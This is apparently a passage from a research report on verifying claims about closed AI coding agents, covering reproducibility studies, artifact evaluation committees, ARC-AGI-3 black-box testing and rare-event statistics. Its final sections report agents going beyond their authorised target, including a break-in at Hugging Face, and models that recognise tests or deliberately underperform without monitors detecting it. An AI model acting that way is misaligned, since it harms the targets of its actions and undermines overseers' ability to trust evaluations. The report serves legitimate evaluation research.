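The studies chose and scored papers too differently to show that writing a system from scratch is easier than running the authors' code. Raff chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was building, and some covered well-known algorithms also explained in lecture notes. Olszewski and colleagues tried to include every relevant paper at their conferences, and the table counts papers without code as failures. These papers are also not a random sample of computer science. *Quantifying Independently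 Reproducible Machine Learning*, in The Gradient, records that Raff considers his success rate a lower bound because specialists might succeed where he failed, but his choice of well-known methods would raise the rate.

The rates also depend on how long people keep trying. Collberg and Proebsting's rate rose by half without the 30-minute limit, and Raff's longest successful attempt spanned four and a half years. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) therefore used his data to study how long a reimplementation takes, instead of classifying papers as reproducible or irreproducible.

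A failed build is poor evidence that a result is false. Some authors disputed the failures Collberg and Proebsting reported, and according to a wiki summary of their paper, another team later got many of the systems to build, generally with more effort and skill. In the security study, most artifacts failed before they produced any number that could contradict the paper. By Olszewski and colleagues' counts for each conference, 59 artifacts matched the published results and only 11 gave different ones. The artifacts that ran to the end were probably better maintained, so the others might have matched less often. Still, Raff rarely suspected that a false result explained any of his 93 failures. He mostly blamed unclear notation and missing steps or settings.

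A matching score can also be misleading, because a mistake that inflated the score the first time will inflate it again when the same program is rerun. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention one such mistake, code that trains a model on the test data. A reimplementation is more likely to expose such mistakes, because whoever writes the new code is unlikely to repeat them.

A simple calculation shows how much a failed reimplementation should count against a claim. Suppose that false claims always fail and that true claims fail with probability *f*. Bayes' rule then gives

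odds that the claim is false, after a failure = odds before × 1/*f*

The study by Kohler and colleagues gives a rough value for *f*, the chance that an attempt to reproduce a result fails even though the claim is true. Other researchers had already confirmed that the original code of all 48 papers produced the published results, yet the best agents still missed the confidence interval for up to 30% of the estimates. If *f* is 0.3, one failed attempt should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 27%, compared with only 11% if *f* is 0.9.

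For a closed agent, *f* is probably much closer to 0.9, since its developer seldom publishes anything like a methods section. As with a substitute scaffold, an outsider can get a better estimate by rebuilding a few agents with open scaffolds from their public descriptions alone.

### What carries over to agents

Size is the first obstacle to reimplementing a scaffold. Raff put any algorithm of more than 1,500 lines in his hardest category, and Codex is more than 700 times that length. Mini-SWE-agent's small core would count as easy. Frachtenberg says that systems software can also contain countless assumptions that no paper states, which often makes it infeasible to rebuild from a short description. Claw Code, the community's rebuild of Claude Code, appeared after the source had leaked, so it doesn't show that outsiders can rebuild a closed scaffold. A claim about a single technique is easier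 to test. If a company says that generating twenty patches and taking a vote beats generating one, outsiders can test that in a small scaffold, though this would not verify the product's score.

Raff's findings on settings and replies suggest that a developer could help outsiders a lot without releasing any code, by stating the number of attempts, the cost limits and the exact model version behind a score, and by answering questions from people who fail to match it. Nobody has tested how much this would help with agents, but it would take little effort.

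Some of the reasons research systems couldn't be rebuilt hardly apply to commercial agents. A paying customer doesn't have to email a graduate student or hunt for an old library, because the company has a strong incentive to make its product install and run. The customer's problem is getting the version that produced the published score. Most respondents to Collberg and Proebsting's survey said they had published the version they used, but a commercial scaffold can change several times in a few weeks, as Claude Code did in the spring of 2026.

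Hosted models make this worse, because they run on the provider's computers and the provider can change or withdraw them. When an artifact needed an obsolete software library, Olszewski and colleagues could sometimes still build the library from its source. Outsiders can't restore a withdrawn model whose weights were never public, so they may be unable to reproduce an agent's old score even if its scaffold is fully open.

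In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that used language models for seven kinds of obstacle to reproduction. They inspected the papers and artifacts but did not rerun the experiments. Only 13.3% had none of the obstacles. In 35.5%, the code was missing, incomplete or not runnable, and in 35.9%, licences or other restrictions limited access to something the experiment needed.

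The share of papers with code problems fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. But 40.8% of the 2025 papers failed to identify the version of a model, dataset or software package, a problem the team found in none of the seven papers from 2020. Access problems affected 40.2% of the 2025 papers. The later papers come mainly from three top conferences and the earlier ones from a wider mix, so the change in sample may explain part of these trends.

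*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) reports on reruns of software-engineering studies that had used commercial language models. Only five studies were fit to rerun. The researchers repeated each up to 30 times and could not fully reproduce any of them. Five studies are too few to estimate a general rate, but the repetitions make it unlikely that the failures came from bad luck in a single run.

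When code has to stay closed, Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit their experiment logs, the system's raw outputs and the scoring script. Reviewers can then recalculate the score without running the system. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about 5 minutes for a short scoring script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to publish the patch it produced for every task, so that anyone could rerun the tests. Outsiders could catch scoring mistakes this way, even years after the company had withdrawn the model. They would still have to trust the company's claim that its agent wrote the patches and that the company had not picked the best of several runs.

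## What artifact evaluation committees check and certify

Collberg and Raff were strangers to the authors they contacted, many of whom had little reason to reply. An artifact evaluation committee looks at the code within weeks of a paper's acceptance, when the authors still remember how it works and can earn a badge by helping. The software engineering conference ESEC/FSE set up the first such committee in 2011. Conferences on programming languages, security and computer systems followed, and MLSys' *Call for Artifact Evaluations* offers the same evaluation to authors at its 2026 conference on machine learning systems.

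EuroSys, a large computer systems conference, has run an artifact evaluation committee every year since 2021. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025), written by its chairs from those years, describes how the process works and how many papers got through it.

### How EuroSys evaluates an artifact

Participation is voluntary, and authors apply only after the conference has accepted their paper. They state which badges they want and submit the artifact with an appendix that lists the paper's main claims. In EuroSys' *Artifact Appendix Template*, the first sample claim, C1, is that a system matches the accuracy of the best existing systems while saving storage. Authors then name the experiment that supports C1, labeled E1, and explain how to run it and what result to expect. Authors are also encouraged to estimate the effort,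 for example 30 minutes of human time and one hour of computing.

Three or four reviewers evaluate each artifact. Most are volunteer graduate students or early-career researchers, and each handles one to three artifacts. By 2025 the committee had grown to 98 members.

The reviewers begin with a quick check that EuroSys calls "kick the tires", which took a week in both 2025 rounds. The *evaluator guide* by Crooks, Pirelli and colleagues lists eight questions for them to answer. Some are about the paper, such as what its central claims are and how the artifact relates to each. Others are practical, such as whether the reviewers have the right hardware and whether they can install the artifact and run one simple experiment to the end. If not, they ask the authors for help while there is still time to fix things.

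In the main evaluation, reviewers run the experiments and compare the results with the paper's. The guide says similar output isn't enough, so reviewers must also read the code until they are confident it does what the paper describes, though they don't need to understand every line.

Authors and reviewers exchange messages through the conference's website throughout the evaluation. Reviewers are anonymous to the authors so that they can be frank. The authors receive each review as soon as it is submitted, and they can repair the artifact and ask for another look until the deadline. According to the guide, an artifact should miss a badge only if time ran out or the authors were unresponsive or unreasonable. The badge therefore describes the artifact after repairs and doesn't show how much help the reviewers needed.

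At the end, the reviewers agree on which of three badges to award. The badges are independent, so a paper can earn any combination.

| Badge | What the committee confirms | Awarded 2021–2025 | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can get the artifact from a lasting public source | 161 | 55% |
| Functional | The artifact is documented and complete, and it runs | 136 | 46% |
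| Results Reproduced | People other than the authors obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifact | 75 | 26% |

The shares in the table come from the yearly counts that D'Elia and colleagues publish, because their percentages for the top badge do not all agree. They write in their introduction that around 50% of accepted papers were considered reproducible, but by their yearly counts it was 75 of 293, or 26%. They also write that 47% of papers applied for the top badge, but in their yearly figures 47% is the average share of participating papers that received it. The participation figures are closer, with a five-year average of 58% and a pooled share of 56% (165 of the 293 accepted papers).

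Judging from the yearly success rates, about 110 papers applied for the top badge and 68% got it. The success rate was unusually low in 2023, when 8 of about 20 applicants succeeded. The chairs blame very long experiments, scarce hardware and poor packaging. In the other years, about three quarters of applicants succeeded.

That is far above the 20% of artifacts that produced the published results in the 2023 security study by Olszewski and colleagues, but the two groups are hardly comparable. The EuroSys authors chose to apply, prepared their code for evaluation and answered questions. *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (2021) also observes that most software engineering artifacts get the badges their authors request. Many papers without a badge never went before a committee, so a missing badge is poor evidence that a result is wrong.

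### What a badge leaves open

The largest gap is probably that the authors write the list of claims. The paper's reviewers have their own view of which results matter, but they don't share it with the artifact committee. D'Elia and colleagues say the committee usually awards badges after running only some of the paper's experiments. The definition of the top badge mentions the "main results" but doesn't require the committee to check all of them. Several times, reviewers asked authors why they had left out a part of the paper that seemed important, and the chairs could do little except mediate.

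A company in the same position could test its agent on four benchmarks and report only the three on which it did well. A committee could confirm all three scores, and readers would still have a misleading picture of the agent.

The other badges also require less than their names suggest. EuroSys, like many conferences, awards the Functional badge if a minimal example runs. Reviewers have to decide for themselves how close a reproduced number must be, since even two runs on the same machine differ slightly. A successful rerun also does not prove that the original run happened as reported.

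Vague criteria lead to different verdicts on the same artifact. For *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two team members independently reviewed 24 artifacts using a draft scoring guide and agreed on the final badges for only 13. They had understood the rules differently, for instance on whether the Functional badge requires a full reproduction or just a representative run. After the team settled such questions, the same two reviewers agreed closely on 60 other artifacts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They had helped write the rules, so reviewers who hadn't would probably agree less often. Still, much of the original disagreement seems to have been about what the badges meant, which a conference can clarify.

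The same study suggests that AI agents could take over part of the work if the criteria are clear. Codex matched the human verdict on 39% of the 60 artifacts when given only the official badge definitions from the computing society ACM, and on 68% when given the finished scoring guide and step-by-step instructions. An agent the team built for the task reached 71%, at a cost of about 13 cents per artifact. All the systems used the same inexpensive model, so stronger models might do better. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) proposes a more limited use, in which software filters out submissions that do not run, before people review them.

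Reviewers also have little time. The EuroSys committee had six or seven weeks between receiving the artifacts and announcing its decisions in 2022 and 2023, but under three in 2025. The conference can't easily extend this period, because the badges have to be ready when the final papers go to the publisher. Reviewers also disagree about whether they should use the time to debug an artifact or only to judge it, according to *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (Keahey, Richardson and colleagues, 2025).

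### Why remote access earns less trust than a download

Some artifacts need hardware so new, powerful or unusual that they run only on the authors' machines. EuroSys lets reviewers connect to those machines over the internet, but the evaluator guide puts this near the bottom of its ranked list of places to run an artifact, which starts with the reviewer's own computer.

A reviewer who downloads an artifact controls the environment it runs in. They can disconnect the network to see whether the program depends on a hidden service, change the inputs, compare today's copy with last week's, or start again on a clean machine. If the artifact runs on the authors' computer instead, the authors control the environment, and the program may work only because of an undocumented setting or file. A dishonest author could also have the machine return stored results, or replace the program between visits.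 A reviewer with full access to the machine might notice, but would still be relying on it to show what it was running.

D'Elia and colleagues accept that such artifacts require some trust in the authors, and say that reviewing on machines the authors control raises concerns about objectivity. Remote access can still be better than nothing. When researchers at ETH Zurich presented Enzian, a computer they had designed and built, reviewers could hardly get one, so the conference ASPLOS changed its process to let reviewers test it remotely.

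An outsider testing a hosted agent is usually in a weaker position than Enzian's reviewers, because they can't log in to the company's computers and inspect them. Even the people who build on such a service may not know everything about it. Keahey and colleagues point out that authors working in a private or closed environment they did not configure may be unaware of critical details, and so cannot describe them to a reviewer.

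### Whether committees improve the artifacts

If committees work, artifacts they have reviewed should run more often than artifacts they have not. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), using 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four security conferences. ACSAC and WiSec had introduced committees in 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none. The researchers found artifacts for 579 of the papers and generally allowed an hour to get each one working.

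About 35% of the artifacts ran. The two conferences with committees had the highest and lowest rates, 40% at ACSAC and 20% at WiSec. The rates at the two without committees were 36% at EuroS&P and 29% at AsiaCCS. These figures are a crude test of whether committees help, because they include papers from before 2017 and artifacts that never went to a committee.

A better test compares artifacts within each conference. At ACSAC, artifacts that the committee reviewed ran more often than those it did not, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval was −18 to 27 percentage points, so the committee there may have helped, harmed or made no difference.

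Olszewski and colleagues think the procedure explains the contrast. ACSAC's reviewers spend a month going back and forth with the authors, who can correct the artifact several times. At WiSec the authors submit once, and the committee tries the artifact and reports the outcome. The explanation is plausible, and EuroSys works much as ACSAC does, but the evidence for it is thin. The two intervals overlap a good deal, so the study does not establish that one committee helped more than the other. Authors also choose whether to submit, and those with tidy code are presumably more willing, so some of ACSAC's advantage may have existed before the review began.

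Artifacts with higher badges were more likely to run. At the two conferences with committees, the code ran for about a fifth of the artifacts whose highest badge was Available, about half of those with Functional, and two thirds of the 22 with Results Reproduced. But one paper with all three badges had a public artifact that produced only supplementary figures. Another had only the Functional badge, yet the team reproduced all of its claims. It had probably not been submitted for a higher badge.

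### How badges age

Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, studied only artifacts with the top badge. They tried to reuse 97 that had earned it at ACSAC or PETS, a privacy conference, in 2020 or a recent year, and succeeded with 43. Around 12% of the 97 could not be found or lacked key parts. Of the complete artifacts, 27% needed resources that may be hard to obtain and 22% did not run within an hour.

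This does not mean that the committees got more than half of their decisions wrong, because a committee has far more than an hour, and an artifact that needs a rare device may work for someone who owns one. Roughly 70% of the artifacts ran when those that were incomplete or needed such resources were excluded. The missing parts are harder to excuse. One cause that D'Elia and colleagues saw was authors accidentally deleting scripts or data while tidying an artifact for its final upload, after the committee had tested it.

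Badges seem especially likely to become outdated when the work uses closed models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) also checked papers with the Reusable badge, which ranks above Functional. After one year, eight of them, about half, no longer met the badge's requirements (the study gives the total as 16 in one place and 15 in another). Four had incomplete artifacts, three did not work and one lacked sufficient documentation. Of the 18 artifacts that the team examined closely, ten did not specify the exact model version, and at least four depended on a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Committees could refuse a badge to any artifact that omits the model version, though they cannot prevent withdrawals.

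### Should committees verify results at all?

Artifact evaluation has always had two purposes, which *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues) describes as validating results and making sure that others can use and extend the work. The paper notes that these purposes only partly overlap. For example, a program can output every published number correctly but be useless for anything else, or be easy to build on even if one of those numbers is wrong.

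*HotOS XIX Panel Report* (De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel discussion at HotOS, a workshop on operating systems. The participants agreed that a committee should mainly ensure that an artifact is available and usable, and most wondered whether to drop the reproducibility badge. Reproducing results takes authors and reviewers a lot of time, and the students who do most of it learn little. First- and second-year students may lack the experience to do it well. Some participants also feared that badges discourage research on hardware, which is hard to package. Most saw too little evidence of fraud in computer science to justify thorough checks, and thought that any reproduction could wait for later research.

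D'Elia and colleagues start from the opposite aim. For them, artifact evaluation exists to make science more trustworthy by ensuring that published results are accurate. In practice the distance is smaller, since they want conferences to make some form of evaluation mandatory but consider reproducibility too elusive to require of every paper. (Pirelli helped write both papers.)

The panel is right about the cost, but its suggestion to leave reproduction to later research is less convincing. Later researchers seldom reproduce results, so a number the committee does not check will probably go unchecked. *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* searched ACM's records for software engineering artifacts from 2015 to 2020 and found that others had reproduced the results of only about one in 20.

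The case for verification is even stronger for closed agents. Outsiders can't reuse a scaffold they can't access, so a committee that gives up on verification has little left to do. The argument about fraud also carries less weight, because a company that sells an agent gains directly from a higher score and can get one without fraud by choosing the settings that score highest.

Participants from industry replied that their companies could not release artifacts, for legal and competitive reasons. They argued that their results are real because their papers describe widely used systems. Wide use shows that a product is useful, but it is not evidence that the product solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks rather than 70%.

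### What could carry over to closed agents

Committees already have some experience with code that the public can't see. According to *Badges*, the operating systems conference SOSP lets authors earn the Functional and Reproduced badges without the Available badge when they cannot make an artifact public. For USENIX's data storage conference, the *FAST '26 Call for Artifacts* promises that the committee will keep artifacts confidential. A company could in principle show its scaffold to a committee on the same terms, but it might well hesitate to give its most valuable code to three or four volunteers, some of whom may soon work for a competitor.

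Much of the procedure would be useful even if the scaffold stayed closed. The company could first write down its claims, before anyone tests them, in enough detail that a tester could show them to be false. A claim might read "version 2.1 of the agent solves 80% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, with one attempt per task and refusals counted as failures". The company then couldn't explain away a poor result by saying it had meant three attempts.

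However, the company should not be the only one to choose the claims. D'Elia and colleagues propose that a paper's reviewers also write down which results they expect its artifact to support. For an agent, large customers or an independent testing body could similarly add claims, and the published report could list any that the company declined to have tested.

Each claim also needs a named experiment, with the settings, the expected result, the acceptable margin and an estimate of the cost. Writing this down would show that some claims are impractical to check. For example, supporting a claim that an agent deletes files in fewer than one in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs. At two dollars each, those would cost $6,000, excluding the cost of examining the transcripts.

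An early feasibility check would take a few days. The testers would confirm that they can access the version named in the claim, that the terms of service allow the test, that their usage limits are high enough, and that one task runs from start to finish. EuroSys needs this step even though its authors want the evaluation to succeed. Testers have more reason to find obstacles early and report them when a company is less keen on the evaluation.

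A tester might reproduce a score through the company's public interface but be unable to confirm that the scaffold works as the company describes, because that part of EuroSys's review depends on reading the code. Separate badges would show readers which claims had been confirmed. One badge could cover the score, another the description, and a third could confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. Each would need a version number and a date, because the product can change within weeks.

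## Testing a closed agent through its public interface

Anyone with an account can give a closed agent tasks and score the results. This is the simplest form of black-box testing. Unlike tests on a substitute scaffold or a rebuilt system, it measures the product itself, including whatever retries and hidden instructions its scaffold contains.

A good score still means little if the developer has fitted the agent to the tasks. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, by releasing a program that scores 100% on every public task just by replaying moves that people had made. The program would be useless on tasks it had no recordings for. If the test set is hidden, a good score makes it much more likely that the system behind the interface could do tasks of that kind, on that day and with those settings. A low score is harder to interpret, as ARC Prize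 found when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### How ARC Prize runs its tests

The tasks are small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it, depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then, up to a cap,

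level score = (*h*/*a*)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A total of 60% therefore does not mean that a model finished 60% of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%.

ARC Prize's benchmark has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so it has to send the games there. Its *Official Testing Policy* requires every provider to agree to keep none of the data. ARC Prize cannot inspect the servers, and it accepts in the policy that some tasks may leak over time. As a precaution, it monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a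 year. The fully private games are for a competition in which entrants hand over their software.

Keeping tasks secret protects the answers but not the style of the tasks. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. A developer can also raise its score on a hidden set without seeing it, by generating millions of similar tasks and training on them. ARC Prize says it therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

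The testing code is open, and ARC Prize publishes replays showing each move a model made. Replays can be more informative than the score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how two models that had scored under 1% approached the games. An academic panel reviews the method, though not every result. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies but promises in its policy that they get no influence over testing, and it publishes a list of all donors.

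Each result comes from a single run, with a spending cap of $10,000. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a run of that model exceeded the cap and that a hard limit per game would follow. Each of the twelve later runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000. Neither the policy nor the report on Astra explains the exception.

### OpenAI's objection to the standard scaffold

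At first ARC Prize tested every model the same way, with one short prompt and no tools. It reasoned that a truly general system shouldn't need software written for the task, and it had evidence that such software can produce misleading scores. Researchers it hired had built scaffolds after seeing only three of the public games. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, because the builders had in effect solved that game for it, but it stayed at 0% on another game.

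OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026). Its engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began dropping the oldest messages.

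OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings from its API. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other compacted old messages instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and argued that tests should match how people use its models.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5. The comparison is unreliable because the first score comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark describes the public games as easier, but its testing policy describes them as harder. In the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper.

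François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but considered general API settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but he found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

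### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, at six levels of reasoning effort, before OpenAI launched it in early September. ARC Prize gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold ($1,000s) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($1,000s) |
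|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The scaffolds differ in what the model gets back from its earlier turns. In the standard scaffold, the model writes notes and decides which to keep, and anyone can read them. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and uses OpenAI's compaction when the history gets long. ARC Prize can pass the reasoning state back to OpenAI's server but can't read it. Users of Codex are in the same position, because its scaffold is open except for an encrypted block of reasoning.

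The difference between the adapter and the standard scaffold mattered more than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. The headline score of 99.9% is the best of six scores, but the worst is 96.7%, so choosing the best inflated the result only slightly. In the standard scaffold, Astra unexpectedly did much worse at low effort than at none, and with one run per setting, nobody can tell whether that was bad luck.

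The standard score compares models when all must rely on their own visible notes. The adapter score measures what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter setup is closer to what OpenAI's customers get, but using it isn't the same as testing Codex or ChatGPT, which have many other parts. Either score is misleading alone, because the standard score of 62.7% understates what the model can do in practice, and the adapter score of 99.9% depends on closed software that other companies' models don't share. ARC Prize now publishes both, clearly labelled.

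OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a score of 99.9%, which press reports widely compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard scaffold, and admits that TNW had printed the same comparison. In the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With OpenAI's memory features switched on, the nearest Sol figure to compare with Astra's 99.9% is 38.3%, on the public games. Astra was a big advance by either measure, but a smaller one than the headlines implied.

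GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard scaffold with 81.2%. The table on ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, so the two leading models swap places depending on the scaffold. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap of the three, with 97.5% using an adapter and 49.8% in the standard scaffold.

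### How large a gap refutes a score

Suppose a developer reports that its agent solves 70% of 500 tasks, and an outsider finds that it solves 62% of 100 other tasks from the same pool. Both scores depend partly on which tasks happened to be in the sample. The standard error measures how far the difference between them would typically stray through chance alone:

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.053

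The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 8-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Even if the agent was equally good both times, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The outsider has a reason to run more tasks but has not refuted the claim.

If the outsider's score stayed at 62%, about 190 tasks would be enough for the gap between the two scores to reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors. But a gap of 3 points would never reach it, however many tasks the outsider ran, because the developer's sample of 500 leaves its score uncertain by about 4 points either way. Rerunning the developer's 500 tasks would remove much of this uncertainty, since both scores would then come from the same easy and hard tasks, but the outsider would lose the protection of a hidden set.

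The calculation also assumes that the two sets of tasks are equally hard. A tester can check this by running a few other agents on both. If they all score 8 points lower on the hidden tasks, those tasks are probably harder. If only the developer's agent scores lower, it may have been fitted to the public tasks.

ARC Prize used only 55 games, so the standard error from the choice of games could be as high as 6.5 points for a score of 62.7%. Chance can't plausibly explain the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores, especially as both come from the same games. GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6-point gain over GPT-6 Astra in the standard scaffold is less certain. Repeated runs would help, but ten repeats of the run at maximum effort would cost about $260,000.

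### What a clean record shows

Safety claims often concern events that should almost never happen. The figure of about 3,000 clean runs for a claim of "under 1 in 1,000" is one case of a general rule. When the probability *p* of a violation in each run is small, the chance of *n* clean runs is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A tester who sees no violations in *n* runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that

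violation rate < 3/*n* (approximately)

Even a true claim may well fail this test. If the real rate is 1 in 2,000, the chance of 3,000 runs without a violation is only 22%. After one violation, the tester would need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same limit.

Catching a badly wrong claim takes much less work. If the real violation rate is 1 in 100, ten times the claimed limit, a tester who does 300 runs has an 80% chance of seeing at least two violations. An agent right at the limit would produce two or more only about 4% of the time. Outsiders with modest budgets can therefore expect to expose claims that grossly understate the failure rate, but they will seldom be able to confirm that a failure is as rare as a company claims.

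The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Someone could run 30 tasks 100 times each and count 3,000 runs. But if the agent deletes files only in projects with an unusual folder structure, and none of the 30 has one, more repeats won't reveal the problem. Companies have an advantage because they can draw tasks from real work, and outsiders have no comparable supply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

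How much a published rate of zero shows also depends on the number of runs. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible. Its launch post reports that Astra went beyond the target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol without its production safeguards. Zero violations in 100 runs would rule out rates above about 3%, while zero in 3,000 would rule out rates above about 0.1%, which is a large difference for an agent that millions of people use.

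### Checking that the tested system is the one on sale

A black-box result applies to whatever was running behind the interface at the time. Before OpenAI released its o3 model, ARC Prize tested a version that scored 75.7% on an earlier benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* later carried a notice that OpenAI had confirmed the released version was different. Any model tested before launch may differ from the one released, and the company can still change the product after launch without announcing it.

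A tester can detect large changes in an agent by running a set of tasks every week, but small changes are hard to detect this way. If the success rate truly fell from 70% to 67%, a tester drawing new tasks each time would need about 1,800 per round to distinguish the drop from chance. Anthropic found a drop of that size when it ran broader tests on its Claude Code instruction in April 2026. Reusing the same tasks reduces the number needed but gives the developer more chances to collect them.

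Testers also change their own software. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 run, ARC Prize rewrote the default prompt in its standard scaffold to more explicitly invite models to carry information forward. Because the code is open, anyone can see the change and judge whether older scores are still comparable.

The claim can also change. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five metrics had changed after publication, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, doubled to 11.5%, which was measured at a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model checkpoint, the scaffold and the particular run. That may be true, but an outsider should save a dated copy of a claim before testing it.

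Some published results come from a version of the product that ordinary customers never see. OpenAI notes that its Astra results, which include 100% on ExploitBench, reflect a special access level called Daybreak Blue and not the default configuration. OpenAI also ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on the model without its production safeguards. Customers get the model and safeguards together, so if the product refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell which was responsible and can't check a claim about the model alone.

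Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concedes that a model that officially has no tools could be using some behind the API. Nothing in particular suggests that Astra does this, but its replays would look much the same if it did. The tester has still measured what the whole service can do, but has to take on trust that the model did it without help.

### Models that recognise tests

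A black-box safety test assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would in real use. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limits of its alignment results for Astra. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the highlights of the GPT-6.2 system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes beyond the evidence, but rising evaluation awareness would make behavioural tests less reliable.

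If a model recognises 90% of test runs and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs give evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on its violation rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the clean runs give no such evidence. The tester usually doesn't know what percentage the model recognises. Developers estimate it partly by reading the model's reasoning, which an outsider often can't do, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

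Tests of dangerous capabilities have the opposite weakness, because a model could do worse on purpose. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring in OpenAI's adversarial tests, it was able to underperform without the monitors detecting it. This shows that the model can underperform undetected when instructed to, but not that it does so unprompted. A low score on a test of hacking ability, for example, is therefore weaker evidence than it was for earlier models. A high score is still good evidence, since a model can't fake a working exploit.

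Outsiders can make tests harder to recognise by using real code, ordinary requests and files with a plausible history. They may have an advantage over the developer, because a model can't have learned to recognise a test written after it was trained. But realism has limits, because a tester can't let an agent attack a real company to see whether it would.
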